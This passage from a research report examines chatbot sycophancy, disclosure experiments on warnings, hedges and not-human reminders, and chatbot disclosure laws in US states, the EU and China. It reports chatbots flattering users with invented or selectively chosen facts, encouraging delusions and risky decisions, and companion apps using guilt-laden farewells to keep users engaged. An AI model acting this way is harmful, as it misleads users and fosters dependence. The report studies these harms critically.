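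The group that saw random numbers had the most dropouts, which may exaggerate the difference, but probably not by much. The examples shown to the 8.4% group were all true, but none could have proved the participants wrong.

### A perfect reasoner with a flattering chatbot

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used a formal model to test two remedies, telling users about sycophancy and barring the chatbot from stating falsehoods. Their paper, *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, assumes that user and chatbot repeat four steps:

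1. The user voices an opinion on a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. The more strongly the user believes an answer, the more likely they are to voice it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two relevant facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing to the falsehood.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π (pi), it flatters, choosing whatever will best support the opinion and inventing a fact if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
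4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

A user who thinks the chatbot is impartial multiplies the odds of the falsehood by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, for each fact that supports it. If they start undecided, they become 99% sure of the falsehood once they have heard 12 more facts for it than against it. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π to see how often it happened.

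| Chatbot | User | When spirals were more common than with an impartial chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| May invent facts | Thinks it is impartial | At every π from 0.1 up, reaching half of all conversations at 1 |
| States only true facts | Thinks it is impartial | From 0.1 up, though spirals were rarer overall |
| May invent facts | Knows it may flatter | From 0.1 to 0.5 |
| States only true facts | Knows it may flatter | From 0.2 up |

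A truthful chatbot can still mislead by choosing which facts to report. If the user states the false opinion, an impartial chatbot supports it 40% of the time. A flattering one can support it whenever at least one of its two facts favors that opinion, which happens in 64% of rounds (1 − 0.6²).

Telling users about sycophancy made spirals much rarer at every level of flattery. Informed users know how a flattering chatbot chooses its replies, and they estimate how often it flatters (π) from the conversation. Constant flattery is easy to spot, so users soon stop listening when π is above 0.5. Moderate flattery is harder to discount because some of the chatbot's replies are informative. A flattering chatbot that told only the truth misled informed users more than one that could lie, probably because flattery is harder to detect when it consists of selected facts.

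The model's user can't consult friends, a search engine or a second chatbot, whereas Brooks finally gave up his theory after asking Gemini. The researchers also chose the probabilities and the 99% threshold somewhat arbitrarily. So the model can't predict how many real people will spiral. But it does show that disclosure can fail even when the user reasons perfectly and knows far more about the chatbot than a warning label could explain.

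### Warning people about flattery

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested such labels on 2,610 people. Each participant discussed a real conflict from their life with a version of GPT-4o that treated their behaviour as justified. Some saw no label. Others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout the conversation:

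- "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- A warning that the chatbot may agree with users even when they are wrong.
- The same warning, with a statement that this harms people's relationships and wellbeing.

The not-human banner had no detectable effect on any outcome. Both warnings about agreement made people trust the chatbot less, rate it as less objective, and say they were less likely to use it again. These effects were small, between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. At that size, a person who saw a warning would give a lower rating than one who saw no banner about 53% to 55% of the time.

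The warnings didn't detectably change what people thought about the conflict. Participants who saw a banner were about as sure they had been in the right, and about as willing to apologise or make amends, as those who saw none. They also felt just as understood and cared for. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through these feelings, which a warning about accuracy doesn't affect. They also suggest that people believe the warning but assume it applies to someone else.

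The results don't rule out a small benefit. Within the margins of error, the warnings could have reduced people's certainty of being right by up to 0.2 standard deviations, more than the 0.15 that the researchers had decided in advance would be worth detecting. Everyone used the flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much it influenced them in the first place. It probably had some influence, because in Cheng and colleagues' earlier experiment a similar chatbot left people more certain that they had been in the right, and less willing to make amends, than one that disapproved of their behaviour.

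### "I'm not sure, but…"

A hedge on a particular answer might help a user decide which answers to doubt, which a general warning about the chatbot can't do. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 Americans eight hard yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most participants saw a fictional AI search engine's answers, half of which were wrong. For two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, worded either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but…").

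| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly | Answered correctly when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 33.0% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 40.1% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 47.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges led to overall changes small enough to be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, even first-person hedges closed less than half of the gap between people who saw its answers and people who worked without it.

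The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges apparently helped by making people check the AI's answers. In the first-person group, 34% of final answers drew on the person's own internet search when the AI had hedged, compared with 23% of the rest. The hedges improved accuracy overall because the AI was so often wrong. Within that group, a hedge raised accuracy by about 8 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3 or 4 points when the AI was right. If those effects held at other error rates, random hedging would reduce overall accuracy once the AI was wrong less than about 30% of the time.

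First-person hedges also lowered people's interest in using the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. A company that trains its chatbot on approval or return visits might therefore train away useful hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models systematically fail to convey their uncertainty, so people may rely on wrong answers.

Giving people more detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions along with GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants saw either no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on each uncertain word.

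Shaded words increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Scores for each step made people less sure of their own answers, but also less likely to check them. People who saw these scores clicked on links for an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% without scores, and searched the web less. They may have checked less because a detailed diagram of uncertainty looks as if someone has already done the checking. Accuracy ranged from 62% to 66% and didn't differ significantly between the groups, but each group had only 48 people. The AI's scores also often overstated how likely it was to be right, so better scores might have helped more.

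People also disagree about what "confidence" means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users, who variously took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was right, or how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked its answer.

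Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults an example answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, accompanied by a label, a percentage, sources or no indicator. The indicators had small effects on trust and perceived accuracy, but these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. Participants rated the example but had no decision to make, so the experiment is better evidence about impressions than about reliance.

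In a separate survey of 1,000 users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health or medical advice, compared with 58% for relationship and family advice. But Sharma and colleagues found the highest rate of potentially disempowering conversations with Claude in those about relationships and lifestyle, so people may care less about a chatbot's uncertainty where the risk of disempowerment is higher.

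### Calibration

A chatbot is well calibrated if, among the claims it gives a 70% chance of being true, 70% are true, and the same holds for other percentages. Good calibration isn't enough to show a user which answers to check. A chatbot that gets 80% of its answers right and labels every one "80% sure" is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from the labels which answers are more likely to be wrong.

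The value of a hedge depends on a ratio like the one for agreement:

hedge factor = P(hedge if the answer is wrong) / P(hedge if the answer is right)

If a chatbot hedges every answer, it hedges right and wrong answers alike, so the hedge doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong. Constant agreement similarly doesn't help them tell which ideas are right. Users may also learn to skip over the hedges.

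Language models' hedges aren't very informative. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A hedge therefore multiplied the odds of an error by about 2.2, which is useful, but three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. The published rates imply that about 44% of all answers were wrong. Among unhedged answers the figure was still 40%, so the lack of a hedge was little reassurance.

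Some of the questions left out information the models needed. The models attempted 471 answers to such questions, and they first mentioned the gap or stated their assumptions in only 27. Martin's question about resigning has the same problem, because he never mentions his savings.

Hedges work much better when they appear on the answers that are wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people recordings of an AI following someone's instructions to place puzzle pieces, in a study titled *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants couldn't see which piece the AI had chosen, so they had to judge from its message whether it had understood. They accepted 78% of wrong placements when the AI used its ordinary messages. When the researchers added a precise description of the piece, and a hedge only where the AI was wrong, participants accepted 36% of wrong placements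 and still accepted 74% of correct ones.

No real system can identify its own errors perfectly, so Poelitz and colleagues also placed hedges according to the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. That estimate picked out errors only slightly better than chance. These hedges could do more harm than good, because people trusted them without making better decisions. Better wording can't fix this because it doesn't make the underlying estimate more accurate.

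All these tests of hedging used questions with right answers. Nobody can check whether Martin's "true self" is refusing a life too small for it, so no percentage could be well calibrated for that claim. The honest disclosure would be that the chatbot has no grounds for the claim. About the resignation, the chatbot could list the facts it lacks instead of giving a percentage. These experiments didn't test whether such a list changes what people do about a job or a marriage.

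### Reminders that a chatbot isn't human

Some lawmakers have chosen a simpler disclosure. New York requires companion chatbots to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that such reminders may not work and could hurt isolated people.

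They first argue that people who form attachments to chatbots generally know that they are talking to a chatbot. This was true of Ayrin and of the man with a romantic persona in Vecchione and colleagues' study.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also argue that reminding users a chatbot isn't human could strengthen their attachment to it. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or tell their colleagues. Confiding tends to make people feel closer, so a reminder that encourages them to reveal more might also increase their attachment. Each step is plausible, but Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't cite an experiment in which reminders had this effect.

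Their greatest concern is that reminders could cause distress. Someone who feels alone may find comfort in a chatbot but also feel sad that it isn't a person, and a reminder brings back that sadness when they want company. In an interview, *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo warned that for some vulnerable people this could even increase suicidal thoughts, including a wish to join the chatbot in its own reality. The evidence for this danger is a few tragic cases in which the chatbot's role is unclear. These cases are a reason to test reminders carefully, but they don't show that reminders cause such harm.

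The banner experiment is the most direct evidence, and it gives little support to either side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" didn't detectably change people's trust in the chatbot or how cared for they felt. But participants had one short conversation with a chatbot they had never used before. A long-time user of a companion chatbot could react very differently to the same banner.

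Reminders might be more useful to people who have lost track of what a chatbot is. Even then, "I am a machine" doesn't contradict the belief that the machine is conscious, or that it has discovered a new kind of mathematics. Brooks always knew that Lawrence was a chatbot. To address his actual mistake, a reminder would have had to state that Lawrence's praise was not evidence and that no mathematician had checked the theory.

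Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think the risk of reminders depends on the subject of the conversation. Rather than abolish reminders, they want researchers to find out when to send them and when to pause them. A company could, for instance, explain what the chatbot is at the start of a calm conversation and hold back a scheduled reminder while someone is describing a bereavement.

### A trial that would measure dependence

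None of these disclosure trials measured dependence. The banner experiment came closest by asking people how likely they were to use the chatbot again for similar questions. Ibrahim and colleagues write that the warnings "reduce dependence", but a single answer from each person after one conversation can't show that.

A better trial would recruit adults who already discuss personal matters with a chatbot several times a week and follow them for three months. It would randomly assign them to five groups:

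- no disclosure
- regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human
- a warning that it tends to agree with users
- a statement, whenever it gives personal advice, of what it doesn't know
- no disclosure, but a chatbot trained to flatter less

The last group would show whether changing the chatbot works better than describing its faults.

The researchers could ask people after each conversation whether it had helped, then check how soon they came back. If people return just as quickly after unhelpful conversations as after helpful ones, they probably aren't coming back because the chatbot is useful. The researchers could also take the chatbot away for the final two weeks to see whether people can easily do without it.

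Weekly questionnaires would show how people felt in the meantime. The researchers could reuse Kirk and colleagues' questions on reliance and add some from *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) on spending longer with a companion than intended, feeling an urge to use it more and more, and becoming restless or irritable if barred from it. They would also need to ask about distress soon after each reminder, because a monthly average could hide severe distress on a single evening.

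The trial would have to be large. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, each group needs roughly:

n = 16 / d²

The smallest effect that the researchers aimed to detect in the banner experiment was d = 0.15, which requires about 710 people per group, or 3,550 in all. If a fifth of participants dropped out, they would have to recruit about 4,400.

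Taking away someone's main source of comfort could also do harm, so participants should have a person to call and be able to get the chatbot back whenever they ask. The researchers would record the date of each request and the reason for it.

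## What laws require chatbots to disclose

Twelve American states, the European Union and China have already passed rules requiring companies to tell at least some users that they are talking to a machine. Some rules also restrict flattery, emotional pressure or claims to be a therapist.

### New York's 2025 law and California's SB 243

New York's companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an "AI companion" as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. The system must remember earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, ask emotional questions that the user didn't prompt, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. A chatbot that never asks an unprompted question about feelings therefore seems to fall outside the law. The law also exempts products "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency,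 research or technical help. It plainly covers Replika, but a company could argue that it doesn't cover a general-purpose assistant.

New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires the company to tell all users, adults and children alike, that they aren't communicating with a human. The company must do so when an interaction begins, though no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The law would require one notice a day for someone who chats for five minutes a day, like the average participant in the ChatGPT trial, and four for someone who talks for ten hours without a break.

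A company that offers an AI companion must also have a protocol for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts or self-harm, according to Counsel Stack's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2026). The attorney general can sue over violations of either duty and seek up to $15,000 a day, according to the New York State Senate's *Enforcement*.

California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) applies to chatbots based on what they can do, regardless of what their makers designed them for. It covers systems that give human-like replies and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, along with some video game characters and voice assistants. The law probably covers ChatGPT and Claude, since people use them for much more than work.

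California requires a company to tell adults that its chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking they were talking to a human. Few people who open ChatGPT think that, so OpenAI could probably comply without ever showing an adult a notice. If a company knows that a user is under 18, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, then repeat the disclosure and suggest a break at least every three hours.

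California requires a crisis protocol too, and companies must publish its details. From July 2027 they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. In New York the attorney general enforces the law on the state's behalf, while in California people injured by a violation can sue for themselves. They can recover their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

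### What twelve states have in common

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve laws that states had passed by 1 September 2026. The New York, California and Hawaii laws were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require some form of identity disclosure and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

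State chatbot disclosure laws vary widely. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", while most others cover only bots that seem human and sustain a relationship with the user. Some laws require one notice at the start, and others require the notice to be repeated. Washington bars chatbots from expressly claiming to any user that they are human, but several states apply that rule only when the user is a minor.

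Most of the laws also restrict engagement tactics, again only for minors. These tactics include awarding points for continued use and discouraging a child from asking an adult for help. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* notes that Oregon's and Washington's laws also cover messages to minors that simulate abandonment, which resemble the pleas companion apps make when users say goodbye.

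Several states bar chatbots from posing as licensed mental health professionals, and Colorado extends this to other health care providers, dietitians and lawyers. These rules cover only professions that states license, so a chatbot that claims to be a prophet or to see someone's true self doesn't break them. Father Justin, the chatbot that granted absolution, wouldn't have broken them either.

Two of the twelve states have since passed stricter laws. California's governor signed a new chatbot law on 10 September 2026 as part of a package of 13 child-safety bills, according to MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). Developers must assess the risks their chatbots pose to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot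 behavior with kids* (2026). New York's governor signed the second law on 28 October.

### New York's twelve unsafe features

The new law, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. When a chatbot is talking to a minor, the law bars it from:

- suggesting that it is human, alive or feels human emotions
- implying that it has a personal relationship, a professional relationship or an "authority figure role" with the user
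- giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals, even if the user asks
- flattering the user or being sycophantic
- asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions
- using health or personal information that the user gave more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session
- deceiving minors about being a machine without feelings
- simulating companionship or deceiving minors in any other way that the attorney general specifies
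- promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
- encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help
- putting engagement ahead of its safety guardrails
- producing or facilitating sexually explicit material

The ban on an "authority figure role" is the closest any of these laws comes to naming a guru-like persona. The law also covers far more products than New York's first law. It applies to any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, and it exempts a research or productivity tool only if the tool can't discuss anything else.

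The law's age checks will affect adults too. A company may offer the twelve features only after establishing that a user is not a minor, and it can't just take the user's word for it. It must offer at least two ways to check, one of which either doesn't rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. An adult who refuses to be checked would get the version meant for teenagers, which can't give opinions or compliments or draw on what the user confided in earlier conversations.

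An adult who passes the check gets no protection from flattery or claims of authority. If Martin and Allan Brooks lived in New York, both would pass, and the chatbot could keep telling them they were remarkable.

Some of the restrictions could also make chatbots less safe. Suppose a 16-year-old mentions self-harm on Monday and asks on Wednesday how many painkillers are in a packet. Read literally, the 12-hour rule stops the chatbot from using Monday's message to interpret Wednesday's question. The ban on unprompted emotional questions might also keep it from asking whether the teenager is safe. The new law leaves the 2025 crisis protocol in place, so the attorney general may have to clarify how the two apply together.

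### The EU AI Act

The EU's rules apply to all kinds of chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies to design systems that interact with people so that users learn they are dealing with AI by their first interaction. As in California, companies are exempt when this is already obvious to a reasonable person. The article doesn't require repeated reminders.

Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans certain manipulative practices. A system breaks the main rule if it meets all of these conditions:

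1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision.
3. People make a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The ban applies even if the company didn't intend the distortion. A separate rule bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation in ways that cause similar harm. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, compared with €15 million or 3% for failing to disclose that a system is AI.

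These conditions are hard to meet. The most effective farewell line in the experiment with Jessie kept people for about a minute and a half, which is not significant harm. Quitting a job might qualify, but a regulator would still have to show that Martin's chatbot had used a manipulative or deceptive technique and that he wouldn't have resigned without it. The ban is poorly suited to dependence that builds up over months with no single harmful decision.

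### China's rules on human-like services

China's measures took effect on 15 July 2026 and address dependence most directly. According to the law firm City-Yuwa's complete Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), they cover services that imitate a person's character and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants and education when these involve no such interaction.

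Article 10 bars providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. Article 8 prohibits catering to users so excessively that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships are damaged. It also prohibits psychologically manipulating users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. These rules apply to both adults and children, and minors also can't have virtual partners or relatives.

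Article 18 of China's rules for AI companion services requires providers to tell all users that they are dealing with AI. If a provider finds that a user shows signs of excessive dependence, it must remind them again in a conspicuous way, such as with a pop-up. A separate rule requires a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use. The full text applies this rule to all users, although Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) presents the reminder as a response to signs of dependence.

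It is less clear whether providers must actively look for dependence, because the duty to show a pop-up begins only once they have found it. But Article 10 requires providers to be able to warn users about excessive dependence, and Article 13 requires them to identify users' safety risks promptly while protecting privacy. Together, these rules imply some monitoring, though the measures set no test or threshold. Providers must also submit safety assessments that cover how long people use the service, but Just Security points out that the assessments do not include dependence as a separate category.

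If a user asks to leave, the provider must promptly end the conversation and can't obstruct their exit. This rule prohibits the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found in five companion apps. In a life-threatening crisis, the provider must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

### The duties compared

| Law | Identity disclosure | Uncertainty disclosure | Limits on engagement tactics | Limits on claimed professional authority | Crisis protocol |
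|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | All users, at the start and every three hours | None | None | None | Yes |
| California SB 243 | Adults who might be misled; all known minors, with reminders every three hours | None | Break reminders for known minors | None | Yes, published |
| The other ten states in the comparison | Yes, but timing varies | None reported | Usually for minors only | In several states | Yes |
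| New York S. 9051-B | No notice, but no posing as human to minors | None | Bans flattery and emotional appeals to minors | Bans implying a professional relationship or authority role with minors | Bans promoting self-harm to minors |
| EU AI Act | All users, unless it is obvious | None | Bans manipulation likely to cause significant harm | No specific rule | None |
| China | All users, with another notice for signs of dependence | None | Bans inducing dependence and obstructing exit; time reminder every two hours | Health and finance services must follow those sectors' rules | Yes, including emergency contacts |

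None of the laws described above requires a chatbot to tell users how well founded a particular claim is, or to announce that it has changed from planner to coach or from coach to guide. China's pop-up comes closest because it responds to a change in the user, but it only tells users that the content comes from AI, which Martin already knew.

Requiring chatbots to disclose their uncertainty about each claim would be difficult, because models don't hedge most of their wrong answers. Requiring them to tell users when they take on a new role seems more practical, at least when the user has asked for the role, because the request can trigger the notice.

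### The case for mandates

The basic argument for a legal duty is that companies can drop voluntary safeguards. Character.AI restricted minors' access to some features, but the states object in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) that a new owner could reverse this. Competition can also undo safeguards. If a company makes its chatbot do less to keep users talking and loses users to a competitor that doesn't, it has a reason to reverse the change, which a law binding both companies would remove.

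Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember, argues for repeated notices in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. He says that people who know they are talking to AI can still begin to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts this. His hypothesis is reasonable, but a not-human banner had no detectable effect in the one large experiment that tested it.

Just Security argues for regulating dependence itself, for adults as well as children, because a product can make people dependent without mentioning suicide or pretending to be human. The controlled trials with adults give this some support, but they didn't measure dependence. A regulator would also need a way to distinguish dependence from ordinary comfort.

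### Objections

The most immediate problem with New York's new law is that its terms are vague. In LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a teenager asks which of two essay openings is better and the chatbot replies "I prefer the second", it may have given a forbidden opinion. The Business Council of New York State argued that the bill would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. That may exaggerate the bill's effect, but a cautious company could well exclude minors rather than test the law's limits.

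Companies also complain about having to follow many different laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. This is a minor burden for identity notices, because a company could satisfy both New York and California with one message every three hours telling users that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Rules on chatbot behavior are harder to combine, because each state defines manipulation, companionship and professional claims differently.

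In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) objects to age checks for all users because they force companies to collect more personal information. She proposes that parents mark a device as a child's when they set it up and that apps check for this mark. Adults would then avoid the age check, but the system would fail whenever a parent didn't set the mark or a child used another device. New York limits the privacy risk of age checks by requiring companies to delete the information immediately afterward.

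Ambrose also advises lawmakers not to rely on warning labels, regulate time limits or "scapegoat sycophancy". The banner experiment supports her advice on labels, but the three-week trial of a sycophantic chatbot gives lawmakers some reason to worry about sycophancy.

In the United States, free speech protections limit what a state can require. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court has generally been lenient towards laws that make businesses disclose plain facts, so a required notice that a chatbot is a machine is fairly safe from legal challenge. A ban on opinions or flattery restricts what the chatbot writes, and courts usually examine such restrictions more strictly. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a suit against Character.AI over a teenager's death, a federal judge declined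 to rule that it does.

Age checks raise a separate free speech issue. The Supreme Court upheld them for pornography sites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), but New York will require an age check before a chatbot can offer opinions to an adult.

### Enforcement so far

New York's 2025 law and SB 243 appear to have led to no public penalties. Governor Kathy Hochul reminded AI companies in a November 2025 open letter that New York's law was in effect (WSHU, *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots*, 2025). The Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they tested companion chatbots. Just Security found that nearly a year later the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

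States have instead used older consumer protection laws. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general filed coordinated suits against OpenAI. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, their central claim is that OpenAI unfairly and deceptively marketed ChatGPT as safe. These laws have an advantage because they don't require a state to prove that ChatGPT is a "companion".

In China, the largest companies changed their products before any reported fine. Doubao and Qwen, which had about 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March 2026, shut down their user-built personas around 15 July after about ten days' notice. Some people lost characters they had modelled on dead relatives, and others lost a companion they regarded as a lover. The general-purpose assistants stayed available, although Just Security notes that a writing assistant can turn into a confidant. Smaller companion apps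 kept running, so attached users could move to one of them.

China's measures themselves cap fines at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when someone's life or health has been harmed. Fines under New York's 2025 law could reach that amount in two days. The Chinese authorities' power to suspend a service is probably a much greater threat to a large company than the fines.

Character.AI's bankruptcy has raised the problem of what happens to users' conversations, which identity notices don't address. In November 2026, a coalition of 42 attorneys general opposed the company's plan to sell its platform and the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The auction was due on 1 December, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). China's measures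 bar providers from giving users' chats to third parties without clear consent, unless another law allows it. SB 243 has no such rule, so a company that reminds teenagers every three hours that the chatbot isn't human can later sell their chats without breaking that law.
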